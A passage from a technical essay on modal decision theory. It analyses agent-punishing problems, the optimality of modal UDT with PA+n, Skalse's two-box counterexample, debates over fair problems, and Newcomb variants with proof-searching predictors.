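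drnickbone contrasted these problems with one in which the predictor checks whether the player runs TDT and leaves the second box empty if so. That predictor discriminates against a kind of player. In the two problems above, the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes, and players who take the same boxes get the same money.

Commenters soon noticed that the ten-box problem can be adapted to work against any decision theory by replacing the simulated TDT agent with one that follows that theory. One compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Another objected that the description is circular. The predictor simulates an agent on a problem that the simulation helps to define, and the wording doesn't guarantee that such a problem exists.

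### The formal version

Fallenstein answered that objection for modal decision theories, the day before posting the optimality theorem. Take any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. Let B₁, …, Bₘ, or B for short, be the formulas for T's action on the problem we are about to define. The problem gives outcome 2 to anyone who does what T does and outcome 1 to everyone else:

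P₁(a) = ¬(a ↔ B), P₂(a) = a ↔ B.

If there are more than two outcomes, the remaining formulas are ⊥. Fallenstein calls this T's "evil" problem. It is an *agent-punishing problem* with target T.

The definition is circular, because B depends on the problem and the problem depends on B. Fallenstein uses the fixed-point theorem to find a solution. In this case we can also write the solution down directly. When T itself is the player, a is B, so P₁ becomes ¬(B ↔ B), which is a contradiction, and P₂ becomes B ↔ B, which is a tautology. T therefore faces a universe in which outcome 2 provably occurs whatever T does. So we can define

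Bᵢ = Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥).

These are closed formulas, and they mention neither the problem nor the player.

It remains to check four things.

1. *P is a modal decision problem.* Its first two formulas are the negation of a formula and the formula itself, so exactly one of them is true whatever we put in the slot.
2. *P is provably extensional.* B may contain boxes, but it contains no action variables, so the variables in P occur only outside □. If two agents agree on every action, either both agree with B or neither does.
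3. *B really is T's action on P.* GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)) for every i, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that any other solution is provably equivalent.
4. *T loses.* It gets outcome 2, since P₂(B) is a tautology. Exactly one of B₁, …, Bₘ is true, so there is some action i that T does not take. Constant agent i differs from B and gets outcome 1.

The proof makes no assumptions about how T reasons, and the problem it produces can be simple. If T always takes action 1, P rewards every other action. With two actions, this is the choice between 5 and 10 dollars with the 5 listed first, which modal UDT solves with PA alone. The more capable T is, the harder P is for other agents to solve by reasoning.

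### Modal UDT as the target

Suppose the target is modal UDT searching for proofs in PA, with two actions and two outcomes. When it faces its own punishing problem, U₁ is ⊥ and U₂ is ⊤. The test for "action i leads to outcome 1" therefore reduces to □¬Aᵢ, and both tests for outcome 2 succeed. The agent takes action 2 only if the first test fails and the second succeeds:

A₂ ↔ ¬□¬A₁ ∧ □¬A₂.

This is the same equation as in Newcomb's problem with four payoffs. The agent again looks for a way to get something that is out of its reach, and in doing so plays chicken. Evaluated by levels, the equation gives:

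| Level | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |

The actions are 1, 2, 1, 1, …, so the agent takes action 1 and gets outcome 2. Action 2 leads to outcome 1. As in Newcomb's problem, PA cannot prove which action the agent takes, but here it can prove that the agent gets outcome 2.

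In normal form, B₁ is □□⊥ → □⊥, which fails only at level 1. It is also the table entry for "action 2 leads to outcome 1". Its boxes are nested two deep and it holds at every level from 2 up, so the depth bound gives PA+2, but PA+1 is enough. The second column of the next table repeats, from the table above, the action that the problem punishes at each level.

| Level | Punished action | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
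|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | fail | pass | fail | pass | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | fail | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | fail | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 1 |

The agent's actions are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, …, and it gets the best outcome. PA+1 cannot prove that constant agent 2 gets outcome 1, because the entry fails at level 1. But it can prove that the agent itself gets outcome 1 if it takes action 2. The agent takes action 2 only from level 3 on, so only if PA+2 is consistent, and in that case the target takes action 1. The proof uses the agent's own code in place of one missing axiom.

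drnickbone's first problem works out in the same way. To encode it, we start from the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem and let the target's action determine whether the second box is full. If modal UDT with PA plays against a simulation of itself, it satisfies the equation above and gets $1,000,000. With PA+1, facing a simulation of the agent with PA, it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

### Why no n is enough

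The calculation extends to every PA+n. When there are two actions, modal UDT with PA+k gets the best outcome on the problem built against PA+n if and only if k is greater than n.

At levels 0 to n, all of the target's tests pass and it takes action 1. It takes action 2 at level n + 1 and action 1 from level n + 2 on. Action 2 is therefore the right choice at every level except n + 1. The rest depends on where the player's own tests begin:

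- If k is greater than n, the player takes action 1 at level n + 1, because all its tests still pass there. It stays with action 1 until it has received outcome 2 at some level that counts. Then it switches to action 2, which leads to outcome 1 from there on.
- If k equals n, the player is the target.
- If k is less than n, the player takes action 1 at level k, gets outcome 2, and switches to action 2. This works until level n + 1, where action 2 leads to outcome 2 as well. The player has now failed to get outcome 1 from either action. It goes back to action 1, which has led to outcome 2 every time, and stays there.

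Agents that use PA, PA+1, …, PA+n lose on the problem built against PA+n, while agents that use PA+(n+1) or any stronger theory win. With more than two actions, the target tries each of the other actions once before it returns to action 1, and the agent that uses PA+(n+1) still wins.

The sets of problems that the agents win are not nested, since PA can win by luck where PA+1 loses, as an example in the previous section showed. But the class of problems on which PA+n *and every stronger theory in the sequence* succeed grows with every increase in n, because the problem built against PA+n belongs to the class for n + 1 and not to the class for n.

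Such problems don't conflict with the optimality theorem, in which "for every problem" comes before "there is an n". The theorem allows n to be chosen after the problem is fixed, and the problem does not change in response. The agent can still lose if n is fixed first and an opponent then writes the problem.

By the depth bound, however, a provably extensional problem must nest its boxes more than n deep to defeat an agent that uses PA+n. A problem that punishes an agent using PA+1,000,000 would need more than a million nested boxes, and its formula, written out, would not fit on a page.

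Raising n partway through the search doesn't help. On its own punishing problem with two actions, the escalating agent from *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* also takes 1, 2, 1, 1, … by level. Its punishing problem is therefore provably equivalent to PA's, and it loses too, even though its later tests use PA+2 and PA+3. The test that could have secured outcome 1 through action 2 comes too early in the search.

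### An agent with every consistency axiom

A more radical remedy is to give the agent all the axioms of the sequence at once. The idea is implicit in the comments on Fallenstein's post *Third-person counterfactuals*, where Patrick LaVictoire suggested that "action i leads to outcome j" should mean that some true closed formula suffices to prove it, provided that the formula does not prove that the agent doesn't take the action. Fallenstein replied that one only needs to consider the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥. Apart from LaVictoire's proviso, this amounts to provability in PA+ω, which has all of these axioms.

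Nobody in that discussion worked out how an agent that searches for proofs in PA+ω would perform, but the answer follows from results already proved here. The agent runs modal UDT's loop with "PA+ω proves" in place of "PA proves". A halting oracle is enough to run it, because a program can still list all PA+ω proofs.

1. Take any provably extensional problem in GL, with boxes nested d deep. PA+d proves that some best action r leads to the best outcome t, so PA+ω proves it too.
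2. Whatever GL proves, PA proves for every choice of arithmetical sentences. PA therefore knows that the problem is extensional for this agent as well, even though the agent's action may not be a formula of GL. PA can also verify from the code that the agent takes exactly one action.
3. It follows that PA+ω proves "if the agent takes action r, it gets outcome t", and the test for that pair succeeds.
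4. PA+ω is sound, so the rest of the original proof carries over.

A single agent thus gets the best outcome on *every* provably extensional problem that GL can express.

Fallenstein's construction doesn't apply to this agent because the agent isn't a modal decision theory. "PA+ω proves ψ" means that PA proves ψ, or PA+1 does, or PA+2 does, and so on without end, but a formula of GL must be finite. The construction also shows that no modal decision theory always does what this agent does. Such a theory would lose on the problem built to punish it, while this agent loses on none of these problems.

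The escape lasts only as long as the problem has to be written in GL. Suppose we add a second box, [ω], for provability in PA+ω. Then we can write down the agent's action and reward everyone who acts differently. The new box obeys the same laws as the old one, so with two actions the agent satisfies

A₂ ↔ ¬[ω]¬A₁ ∧ [ω]¬A₂.

This is the earlier equation with a new symbol. The agent takes action 1 and gets outcome 2, while action 2 leads to outcome 1. An agent that adds the axiom "PA+ω is consistent" wins for the same reason that PA+1 wins on the problem that punishes PA, but it then has a punishing problem of its own. The sequence of theories continues into the transfinite, as Turing's did, and so do the punishing problems.

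The finite approximations that Fallenstein proposed in the same comment are less successful. These agents try PA first and move on to PA+1, PA+2 and so on, up to some limit, whenever the current theory fails to prove what an action leads to. Fallenstein hoped they would approach optimality as the limit increases. But on the punishing problem for such an agent, PA already proves that each action leads to outcome 2, so the agent never uses the stronger theories and takes the same action whatever the limit is. One problem therefore punishes all these agents.

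### Does the winner only think longer?

A commenter on Fallenstein's post about punishing problems denied that such problems reveal a defect in UDT. The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, because the comment defends "the optimality standard I proposed", and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits that standard to him.

Christiano's first suggestion was that the difficulty disappears if the agent can randomize in a way the world can't observe. The reply in the thread cited drnickbone's ten-box problem, where the predictor needs to know only the probabilities with which the target chooses, not the outcome of its random choice.

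Christiano then argued that such a problem is a computational question slightly too hard for the target. To find the right box, a causal agent has to work out what the UDT agent does, which takes strictly longer than the UDT agent's own computation. The UDT agent can do equally well if we tell it what the causal agent decides. So the causal agent wins because it knows more, not because it is wiser, and one shouldn't expect UDT with ten years to think to match a rival that has eleven.

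In the modal setting, stronger axioms correspond to the extra year, and PA+1's victory over PA fits the description. Constant agent 2's victory doesn't, because that agent computes nothing. Christiano's theorem still covers this case, given the right axioms. PA proves that constant agent 2 takes action 2, but it doesn't prove that this leads to outcome 1. If we add that fact as an axiom, modal UDT gets outcome 1.

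However, the agent with the extra axiom is a new agent. The problem still punishes whatever the old one does, so the new one can benefit from the information. We can't give the target the same help on its own problem, because any axiom we added would make it a different agent. Christiano's defense shows that modal UDT never loses to a rival it fully understands, but modal UDT still loses on the problem built to punish it.

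### Skalse's two boxes

The same construction has appeared in academic decision theory without provability logic. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, supposes that followers of some theory XDT do at least as well as anyone else on every fair problem. In the problem DP(XDT), the player may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. The player knows this rule.

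- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and leave $2,000 behind.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, they get nothing and leave $1,000 behind.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty. Someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT, and better than one who sometimes takes the other box.

The third case goes beyond Fallenstein's theorem, since a modal decision theory always singles out one action. Skalse adds a remark about theories that permit several policies, one of which is to take the opaque box for certain. The remark says that the opaque box then contains $2,000, but under the rule of the problem it is empty, so the followers who do better are those who happen to take the transparent box. Skalse's conclusion still holds: following XDT is not enough to do as well as anyone, and one can build another problem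 to punish a refined theory that tells its followers which box to take. If a theory's advice depends on the player's prior beliefs, one can build those into the problem as well.

When modal UDT uses PA and the transparent box is action 1, it satisfies the same equation on DP(modal UDT) as before, takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. If it uses PA+1 instead, it takes the opaque box in that same problem and gets $2,000.

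Skalse considers three ways of defending XDT. One is to call the problem unfair, but this requires a principle that excludes it. The problem is winnable, and the outcome depends only on the player's action. Whoever sets it up needs to know nothing about the player and only has to compute what XDT recommends, which XDT's followers must be able to do anyway. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists complain that the predictor offers one-boxers better options. A defender of XDT cannot make the same complaint about DP(XDT), because every player finds the same boxes with the same contents.

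One can also deny that followers of different theories face the same problem. Only a follower of XDT who knows this about itself can infer from its own choice what the opaque box contains. Skalse distinguishes situations that are physically equivalent (the same actions have the same consequences), experientially equivalent (the players observe the same things) and epistemically equivalent (the players assign the same probabilities to everything). DP(XDT) is the same problem for everyone in the first two senses but not in the third. If facing the same problem requires epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails, but so do many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because a causal and an evidential decision theorist who can predict themselves will also disagree about what is in the box.

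The last defense is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would otherwise get nothing. This defense judges a theory by what its followers would have received had they chosen differently, which the optimality theorem doesn't do. Skalse finds the defense plausible but incomplete. Taking the opaque box is presumably not a mistake for a follower of some other theory, so what is rational would depend on which theory one follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two players face different problems.

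Provable extensionality fits the physical notion of equivalence, since it ignores what an agent can prove about itself. If epistemic differences matter, the theorem's class of problems is too wide, and Fallenstein's negative result is therefore less troubling. The positive result is unaffected, since a theorem about the wider class also covers the narrower one.

### What should a fair problem exclude?

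Some philosophers have concluded that a decision theory should not be required to get the most money in every problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call this requirement unrealistic and cite Skalse, although their own example, a problem that pays people just for using a particular theory, is cruder than Skalse's. They propose looking for cases where an agent *voluntarily* loses money, meaning that it could have walked away at no cost.

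In the main example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains the money with probability 0.25, so buying loses 25 cents on average. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as already fixed when choosing. The seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is worth $1.50 or more by the buyer's own estimate, and the buyer pays $1 for it.

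Modal UDT passes this test, at least if the seller predicts it by running its code. Any box it buys is then empty, and the formulas for the three outcomes (gaining $2, breaking even and losing $1) contain no □, so PA is strong enough and the agent buys nothing. In an agent-punishing problem, by contrast, the target never pays for anything, but it gets the second-best outcome and misses something that other agents could have had.

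The dispute continues among supporters and critics of functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT that chooses the best output for the function an agent computes. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a symmetry argument to defend the restriction to fair problems. If a problem may pay players according to the theory they follow, every problem that pays a million dollars to causal decision theorists has a counterpart that pays a million to followers of FDT. The two cancel if they get the same weight. This leaves only the problems that pay according to actions, and FDT does well on those.

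The post treats deception the same way. In Newcomb's Revenge, the player gets the million only if it would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a simulated player has to believe it is in the original problem. Modal decision problems rule out this deception because the slot contains only what the agent does on the current problem.

Agent-punishing problems are harder to exclude. They contain a simulation of one fixed theory and no information about the player, so they seem to meet the post's own conditions for fairness. The appeal to symmetry doesn't remove the difficulty either. The mirror image of such a problem gives outcome 1 to agents that do what the target does. When the target is modal UDT, it provably gets outcome 1 there whatever it does, so its first test succeeds and it takes action 1. The mirror image is therefore an ordinary problem that gives outcome 1 for taking action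 1, and modal UDT solves it with any PA+n. The agent with PA wins the mirror image, but the agent with PA+1 wins both it and the punishing problem. The two problems offset each other only when modal UDT is compared with a cruder agent, such as one that always takes action 2.

In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one reader pointed out that another reasonable definition of "fair" would exclude Newcomb's problem, because its predictor penalizes people for taking the option that is causally more useful. Another answered that the choice of word hardly matters if FDT gets better results on a larger class of problems. Provable extensionality is at least a precise criterion. Newcomb's problem meets it when the predictor runs the agent, and so do all of Fallenstein's punishing problems.

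An example from another LessWrong discussion is not extensional. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to at most 10, both get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. The opponent follows logical decision theory, the family that includes UDT and FDT. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the opponent sees that it can't influence a rock and settles for $1. A player who follows the same theory as the opponent can expect at most $5, since the two are in the same position. The post concluded that the rock is more rational. But the opponent would refuse to settle for $1 against a robot that someone had built to say "$9" in order to exploit it. The rock and the robot name the same number and get different amounts, which can't happen in an extensional problem.

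## Problems that depend on a prediction of the agent

The rock and the robot get different amounts for naming the same number because the opponent responds to what it can work out about each of them. In the modal framework, a predictor reasons by proof, so the agent's action appears inside □ in the problem's formulas. Such problems are usually not provably extensional, and the optimality theorem doesn't cover those that aren't. Modal UDT still takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome, but that outcome isn't guaranteed to be the best available.

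We can still calculate the agent's action level by level, but a table of the problem no longer determines the outcome, so we evaluate the problem's formulas at each level. We use the agent's action at that level where the action appears outside □, and its actions at all lower levels where it appears inside. The calculation has settled when every box, in both the problem and the agent's tests, has the same value at two successive levels that are both at least n.

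### Two universes that no theory wins together

Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff worked out a pair of very simple problems that rule out any general optimality theorem for predictors. Both have two actions and two outcomes. In the first universe, the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action 1. In the second, it gets the good outcome if PA proves that it does *not* take action 1:

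P₁(a) = □a₁ in the first universe, and P₁(a) = □¬a₁ in the second.

In both universes, P₂(a) is the negation of P₁(a). Fallenstein used the first to show that not every problem is extensional. Constant agent 1 wins the first universe and constant agent 2 wins the second, because PA proves what a constant agent does.

**Theorem.** No modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both universes.

1. At level 0, every formula that starts with □ holds. A modal decision theory refers to the outcome only inside □, so at level 0 it takes the same action whatever problem it faces.
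2. Suppose this is action 1. In the second universe, ¬A₁ then fails at level 0, so □¬A₁ fails at every higher level, and the theory gets the bad outcome.
3. If it is action 2, □A₁ fails in the first universe for the same reason.

LaVictoire's own proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can carry out step 1, so it proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory takes the same action in both universes. If the theory won in both, PA would also prove that it takes action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. PA would therefore prove its own consistency.

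Modal UDT wins the first universe with any PA+n. In the second, modal UDT with PA takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1 and action 2 at every later level. It settles on the rewarded action but still gets the bad outcome, because PA cannot prove that it takes action 2. Stronger axioms don't help, since the agent takes action 1 at level 0 for every n. If we swap the order in which the agent tries the two actions, it wins the second universe and loses the first.

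The optimality proof fails at its first step, which uses what a constant agent gets to infer what the agent would get. The axiom φ would state that constant agent 2 gets the good outcome in the second universe. That is true, but it follows from what PA can prove about constant agent 2, and PA cannot prove the same about modal UDT.

This failure is worse than the one on agent-punishing problems, where a large enough n solves any given problem. In the second universe, no n is large enough, even though an agent that does no reasoning wins.

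### Giving the predictor stronger axioms

The difficulty may come from the predictor, which uses only PA. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers the case where both universes use PA+100 instead. The argument from Gödel's theorem then fails, and the commenter suggests that an agent can win both universes by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also conjectures a general bound for N actions and N problems, where problem i gives the good outcome exactly if PA+M proves that the agent takes action i. Under the conjecture, some decision theory wins all N problems if and only if M is at least N − 1. The reasoning is that a decision theory can vary its behavior more as the proof levels go up.

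For modal decision theories, a calculation by levels shows that the conjecture is false whenever there are at least two actions:

1. At levels 0 to M, PA+M counts as inconsistent and proves everything. So all N problems give the good outcome at those levels, whatever the agent does.
2. A theory's action at level M depends only on the outcomes at lower levels. These are the same in all N problems, so the theory takes the same action at level M in all of them.
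3. PA+M proves that the agent takes action i only if the agent takes it at every level from M on. The theory takes only one action at level M, so it wins at most one of the problems.

The agent that reacts to the result of its proof search therefore fails too, because up to level M the search gives the same result in every problem.

The commenter's idea does have some merit, as a small change to the problems shows. Suppose there are two actions and the predictor uses PA+1. The first problem stays as it is. The second now gives the good outcome if PA is consistent *and* PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, the added consistency condition doesn't change what any agent gets. But at level 0 the second problem now gives the bad outcome while the first still gives the good one, so a theory can distinguish them from level 1 on.

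One theory chooses action 1 if PA proves that the good outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise. In the first problem, it takes action 1 at every level and wins. In the second, it takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 from level 1 on, which is enough to win when the predictor uses PA+1. If the predictor uses PA, no rewording of this kind can help, because the prediction also depends on level 0, where every theory acts the same way in both problems.

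### The altered 5-and-10 problem

In LaVictoire's universes, the agent gets the good outcome only if PA can prove what the agent does. Fallenstein constructed a problem in which the prediction seems not to matter, and modal UDT with PA still chooses badly.

Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. From best to worst, the formulas are

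P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, P₂(a) = ¬a₁, P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

(Fallenstein's write-up repeats the first formula where the third should be. The third has to contain □¬a₁, or the list would not be mutually exclusive.)

The exception never applies to an agent that takes action 1, because PA is sound and so never proves that such an agent doesn't take it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10, and every agent that takes action 2 gets $5. Agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, but PA can't prove this. At level 1, the agent that always takes action 1 gets $10, while the agent with A₁ = ¬□⊥ takes the same action and gets nothing, because it did not take action 1 at level 0. This comparison confirms Fallenstein's unchecked suspicion that the problem is not provably extensional. The problem shows why the optimality theorem requires *provable* extensionality and not just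 extensionality.

The calculation for modal UDT with PA is short. The tests for $0 never come into play, so the table leaves them out.

| Level | 1 → $10 | 2 → $10 | 1 → $5 | 2 → $5 | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | fail | pass | fail | pass | 2 | $5 |
| 2 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | $5 |
| 3 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | $5 |

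The agent takes the $5 because action 1 pays nothing in the only situation where the agent takes it. That situation is level 0, where PA is inconsistent and therefore "proves" that the agent doesn't take action 1.

Fallenstein reached this result with Löb's theorem. The claim to prove in PA is "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't".

1. Suppose the claim is provable. Then it is provable that action 1 leads to $0.
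2. PA proves that action 2 leads to $5, so the search stops at that test at the latest. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to $10, or that it leads to $5.
3. In either case, PA proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if the claim is provable, the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the claim.

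If the agent did take action 1, PA would prove something false. So it takes action 2.

Fallenstein's write-up contradicts itself about stronger axioms. Early on it states that modal UDT makes the same choice with a stronger proof system, and later that the proof works only for PA. A second table settles the question. With PA+1, level 0 drops out of the tests:

| Level | 1 → $10 | 2 → $10 | 1 → $5 | 2 → $5 | Agent takes | Payoff |
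|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | $10 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | $10 |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | $10 |

The agent takes action 1 at level 0, so from level 1 on PA no longer proves that the agent doesn't take it, and action 1 pays $10. Modal UDT with PA+1 wins, and so does every agent with stronger axioms in the sequence.

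Fallenstein points out that one can write an analogous problem for any of these agents by giving the predictor stronger axioms too. If the predictor uses PA+M, modal UDT with PA+n gets the $10 exactly when n is greater than M. When n is at most M, the agent takes action 1 at level n, where PA+M still proves everything, and gets nothing. It then switches permanently to action 2.

### An agent that raises its axioms as it searches

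If being one step ahead of the predictor is what counts, it might help to let the agent's axioms grow during the search, as the escalating agent of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* does. LaVictoire had made a conjecture about this agent. Let the predictor use PA+m, where m is larger than the number of searches the agent runs, and let the payoff be a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+m proves about that action. Then, he conjectured, the prediction is always correct, and the agent takes the action that is best on the assumption that it is correct. The post gives a counterexample to each half, with m = 100. In both, action 2 pays 5, and the payoff for action 1 depends on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2:

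| | If PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in the first problem | 10 | 0 |
| Action 1 in the second problem | 0 | 10 |

The first problem pays 10 only if PA+100 predicts the agent's action wrongly. The agent first tests whether PA proves that action 1 pays 10. If PA did, the agent would take action 1 and get 10, which requires PA+100 to have proved that it takes action 2. PA+100 would then be unsound, so the test fails. The tests for "action 2 pays 10" and "action 1 pays 5" also fail. The next test succeeds because action 2 does pay 5, so the agent takes action 2. No agent can do better, because PA+100 is sound.

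But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2. At levels 0 to 100, PA+100 counts as inconsistent and proves everything, so action 1 yields 10, the agent's first test passes, and it takes action 1. Level 100 counts for PA+100, so there is no such proof. The agent switches to action 2 only at level 102, so someone outside the problem who reasons in PA+102 can predict action 2. But if we write PA+102 into the problem instead of PA+100, the switch moves up to level 104, and PA+102 no longer proves which action the agent takes.

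A predictor that uses PA+100, which adds a hundred axioms to PA, can't predict the agent even though the agent runs only a handful of searches, the first of them in PA. The agent's searches are about a world that contains the predictor, so whether they succeed depends on what PA+100 can prove.

On **the second problem**, the agent gets 5, while an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10. This is the altered 5-and-10 problem with PA+100 in place of PA, since proving that the agent takes action 2 is the same as proving that it doesn't take action 1. The first test is again whether PA proves that action 1 yields 10. If it did, the agent would take action 1, and PA could verify this. PA would then prove that there is something PA+100 doesn't prove, and hence that PA+100 is consistent, which PA cannot prove. So the test fails, and the agent eventually acts on "action 2 yields 5".

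This time the predictor is right, because the agent takes action 2 at every level from 3 on and PA+100 can prove that it does. The agent misses the 10 because it tests for the best outcome first, with its weakest axioms, and is testing for something else by the time it has stronger ones. Ordinary modal UDT with PA+101, which uses the same axioms for every test, gets the 10.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

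When the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent, modal UDT takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. Now suppose the predictor fills the second box exactly if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. With action 1 for taking one box and action 2 for taking both, the formulas are

- $1,001,000: P₁(a) = □a₁ ∧ ¬a₁
- $1,000,000: P₂(a) = □a₁ ∧ a₁
- $1,000: P₃(a) = ¬□a₁ ∧ ¬a₁
- $0: P₄(a) = ¬□a₁ ∧ a₁.

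Nobody can get the top payoff, because PA would have to prove something false. Constant agent 1 gets $1,000,000.

This is the version of the problem on which Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell program exposed the error in their whiteboard proof. According to the program, modal UDT does whatever its default action is. The corrected proof gives the same answer, and so does a calculation by hand:

| Level | Test that decides | Agent takes | Second box | Payoff |
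|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box → $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both → $1,001,000 | both | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both → $1,001,000 | both | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box → $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |
| 5 | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At level 1 the second box is still full because the agent took one box at level 0, but the agent now takes both. From level 2 on, the predictor has no proof that the agent takes one box, so the second box stays empty. By level 4 each action has had two different payoffs, so every test fails, and PA proves nothing about what either action leads to. The agent then takes its default action, which gets it $1,000 if the default is taking both boxes and nothing if the default is taking one.

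The order of the actions also matters. If we list taking both boxes first, the agent's last test succeeds because PA proves that taking one box leads to $0, so the agent takes one box and gets nothing. The agent uses the default only if every test fails, so it acts even on a proof that an action leads to the worst outcome.

Stronger axioms do not change the outcome here. If one-boxing is listed first, an agent that uses PA+n and faces a predictor that uses PA+M ends up at its default with an empty box, for every n and M. While the box is still full, the agent finds that taking it alone pays only $1,000,000, so it tries both boxes and gets $1,001,000. It keeps taking both until the predictor no longer has a proof that the agent one-boxes.

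The Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot has the same formulas as Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of taking one box. The four payoffs are also in the same order, from defecting alone (the highest) to cooperating alone (the lowest). Modal UDT therefore fails to get FairBot's cooperation. PrudentBot and FairBot itself both get it, so modal agents can achieve mutual cooperation, the best outcome available against FairBot.

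### What a limit on the search adds

LaVictoire found versions of this problem in which an agent of the same design does get $1,000,000 through its reasoning. These versions use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA and prove that PA is sound.

In the favorable version, the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. It runs modal UDT's loop and takes both boxes by default. The predictor uses PA, which is weaker than ZFC, but has no limit on proof length. It searches until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that the agent takes both, and it leaves the second box empty if neither proof exists.

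The argument rests on a lemma. If ZFC has a short proof that the agent finishes its search in a limited time, then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

*The agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it takes one box.*

Here "short" means a length of roughly log N, so for large enough N the agent will come across the proof. Each direction of the statement has its own source:

- *If PA proves it, it is true.* This holds because PA is sound, which ZFC can prove.
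- *If it is true, PA proves it.* This holds because the agent's whole search is a finite computation, and PA can write out the computation step by step. The resulting proof may be extremely long, but the predictor has no limit on length.

From the lemma, the agent can prove that the second box is full exactly if it takes that box alone. The rest follows the order of its tests:

1. It finds no proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000. It would act on such a proof and take one box, and ZFC, which can check any finite computation, would prove that it did. But together with the lemma, the first proof implies that the agent does *not* take one box, so ZFC would be inconsistent.
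2. For the same reason, it finds no proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000.
3. It does find a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box.
4. Since this was a finite computation, PA proves that the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

When neither search has a limit, both halves of the lemma fail. In the table above, the second box is full at level 1 although the agent takes both, and it is empty at level 3 although the agent takes one. Moving to axioms such as ZFC would repair the first half, because ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true. The second half would still fail, because an agent with an unlimited search acts partly on the fact that certain proofs do not exist, and PA often cannot prove such facts even when they are true. Limiting the search replaces "there is no proof" with "there is no proof up to length N", which PA can check case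 by case. This makes the agent predictable, and its strong axioms let it prove that it is predictable.

LaVictoire's other version swaps the two systems. The predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The computer scientist Gary Drescher had described this kind of situation, known as "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev had modeled it formally in 2011. The agent now has enough computing power to work out the predictor's entire calculation:

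1. If the predictor fills the second box, PA proves that the box is full, and so that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent takes both.
2. If the predictor leaves it empty, PA proves that it is empty, and so that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. No better payoff is provable, and the agent takes both.
3. ZFC has short proofs of steps 1 and 2. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the second box empty.

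The agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million because of its extra computing power. It can determine the contents of the box without considering its own choice, so it treats them as settled, as a causal decision theorist does.

One comment on this result suggests that taking both boxes might be correct, because the agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and an agent that can't trust the predictor has less reason to take one box. The commenter still finds the agent's reasoning worrying. PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 and does not prove that it leads to $1,000,000, so the agent has only one answer about the option it rejects, and that answer is unhelpful.

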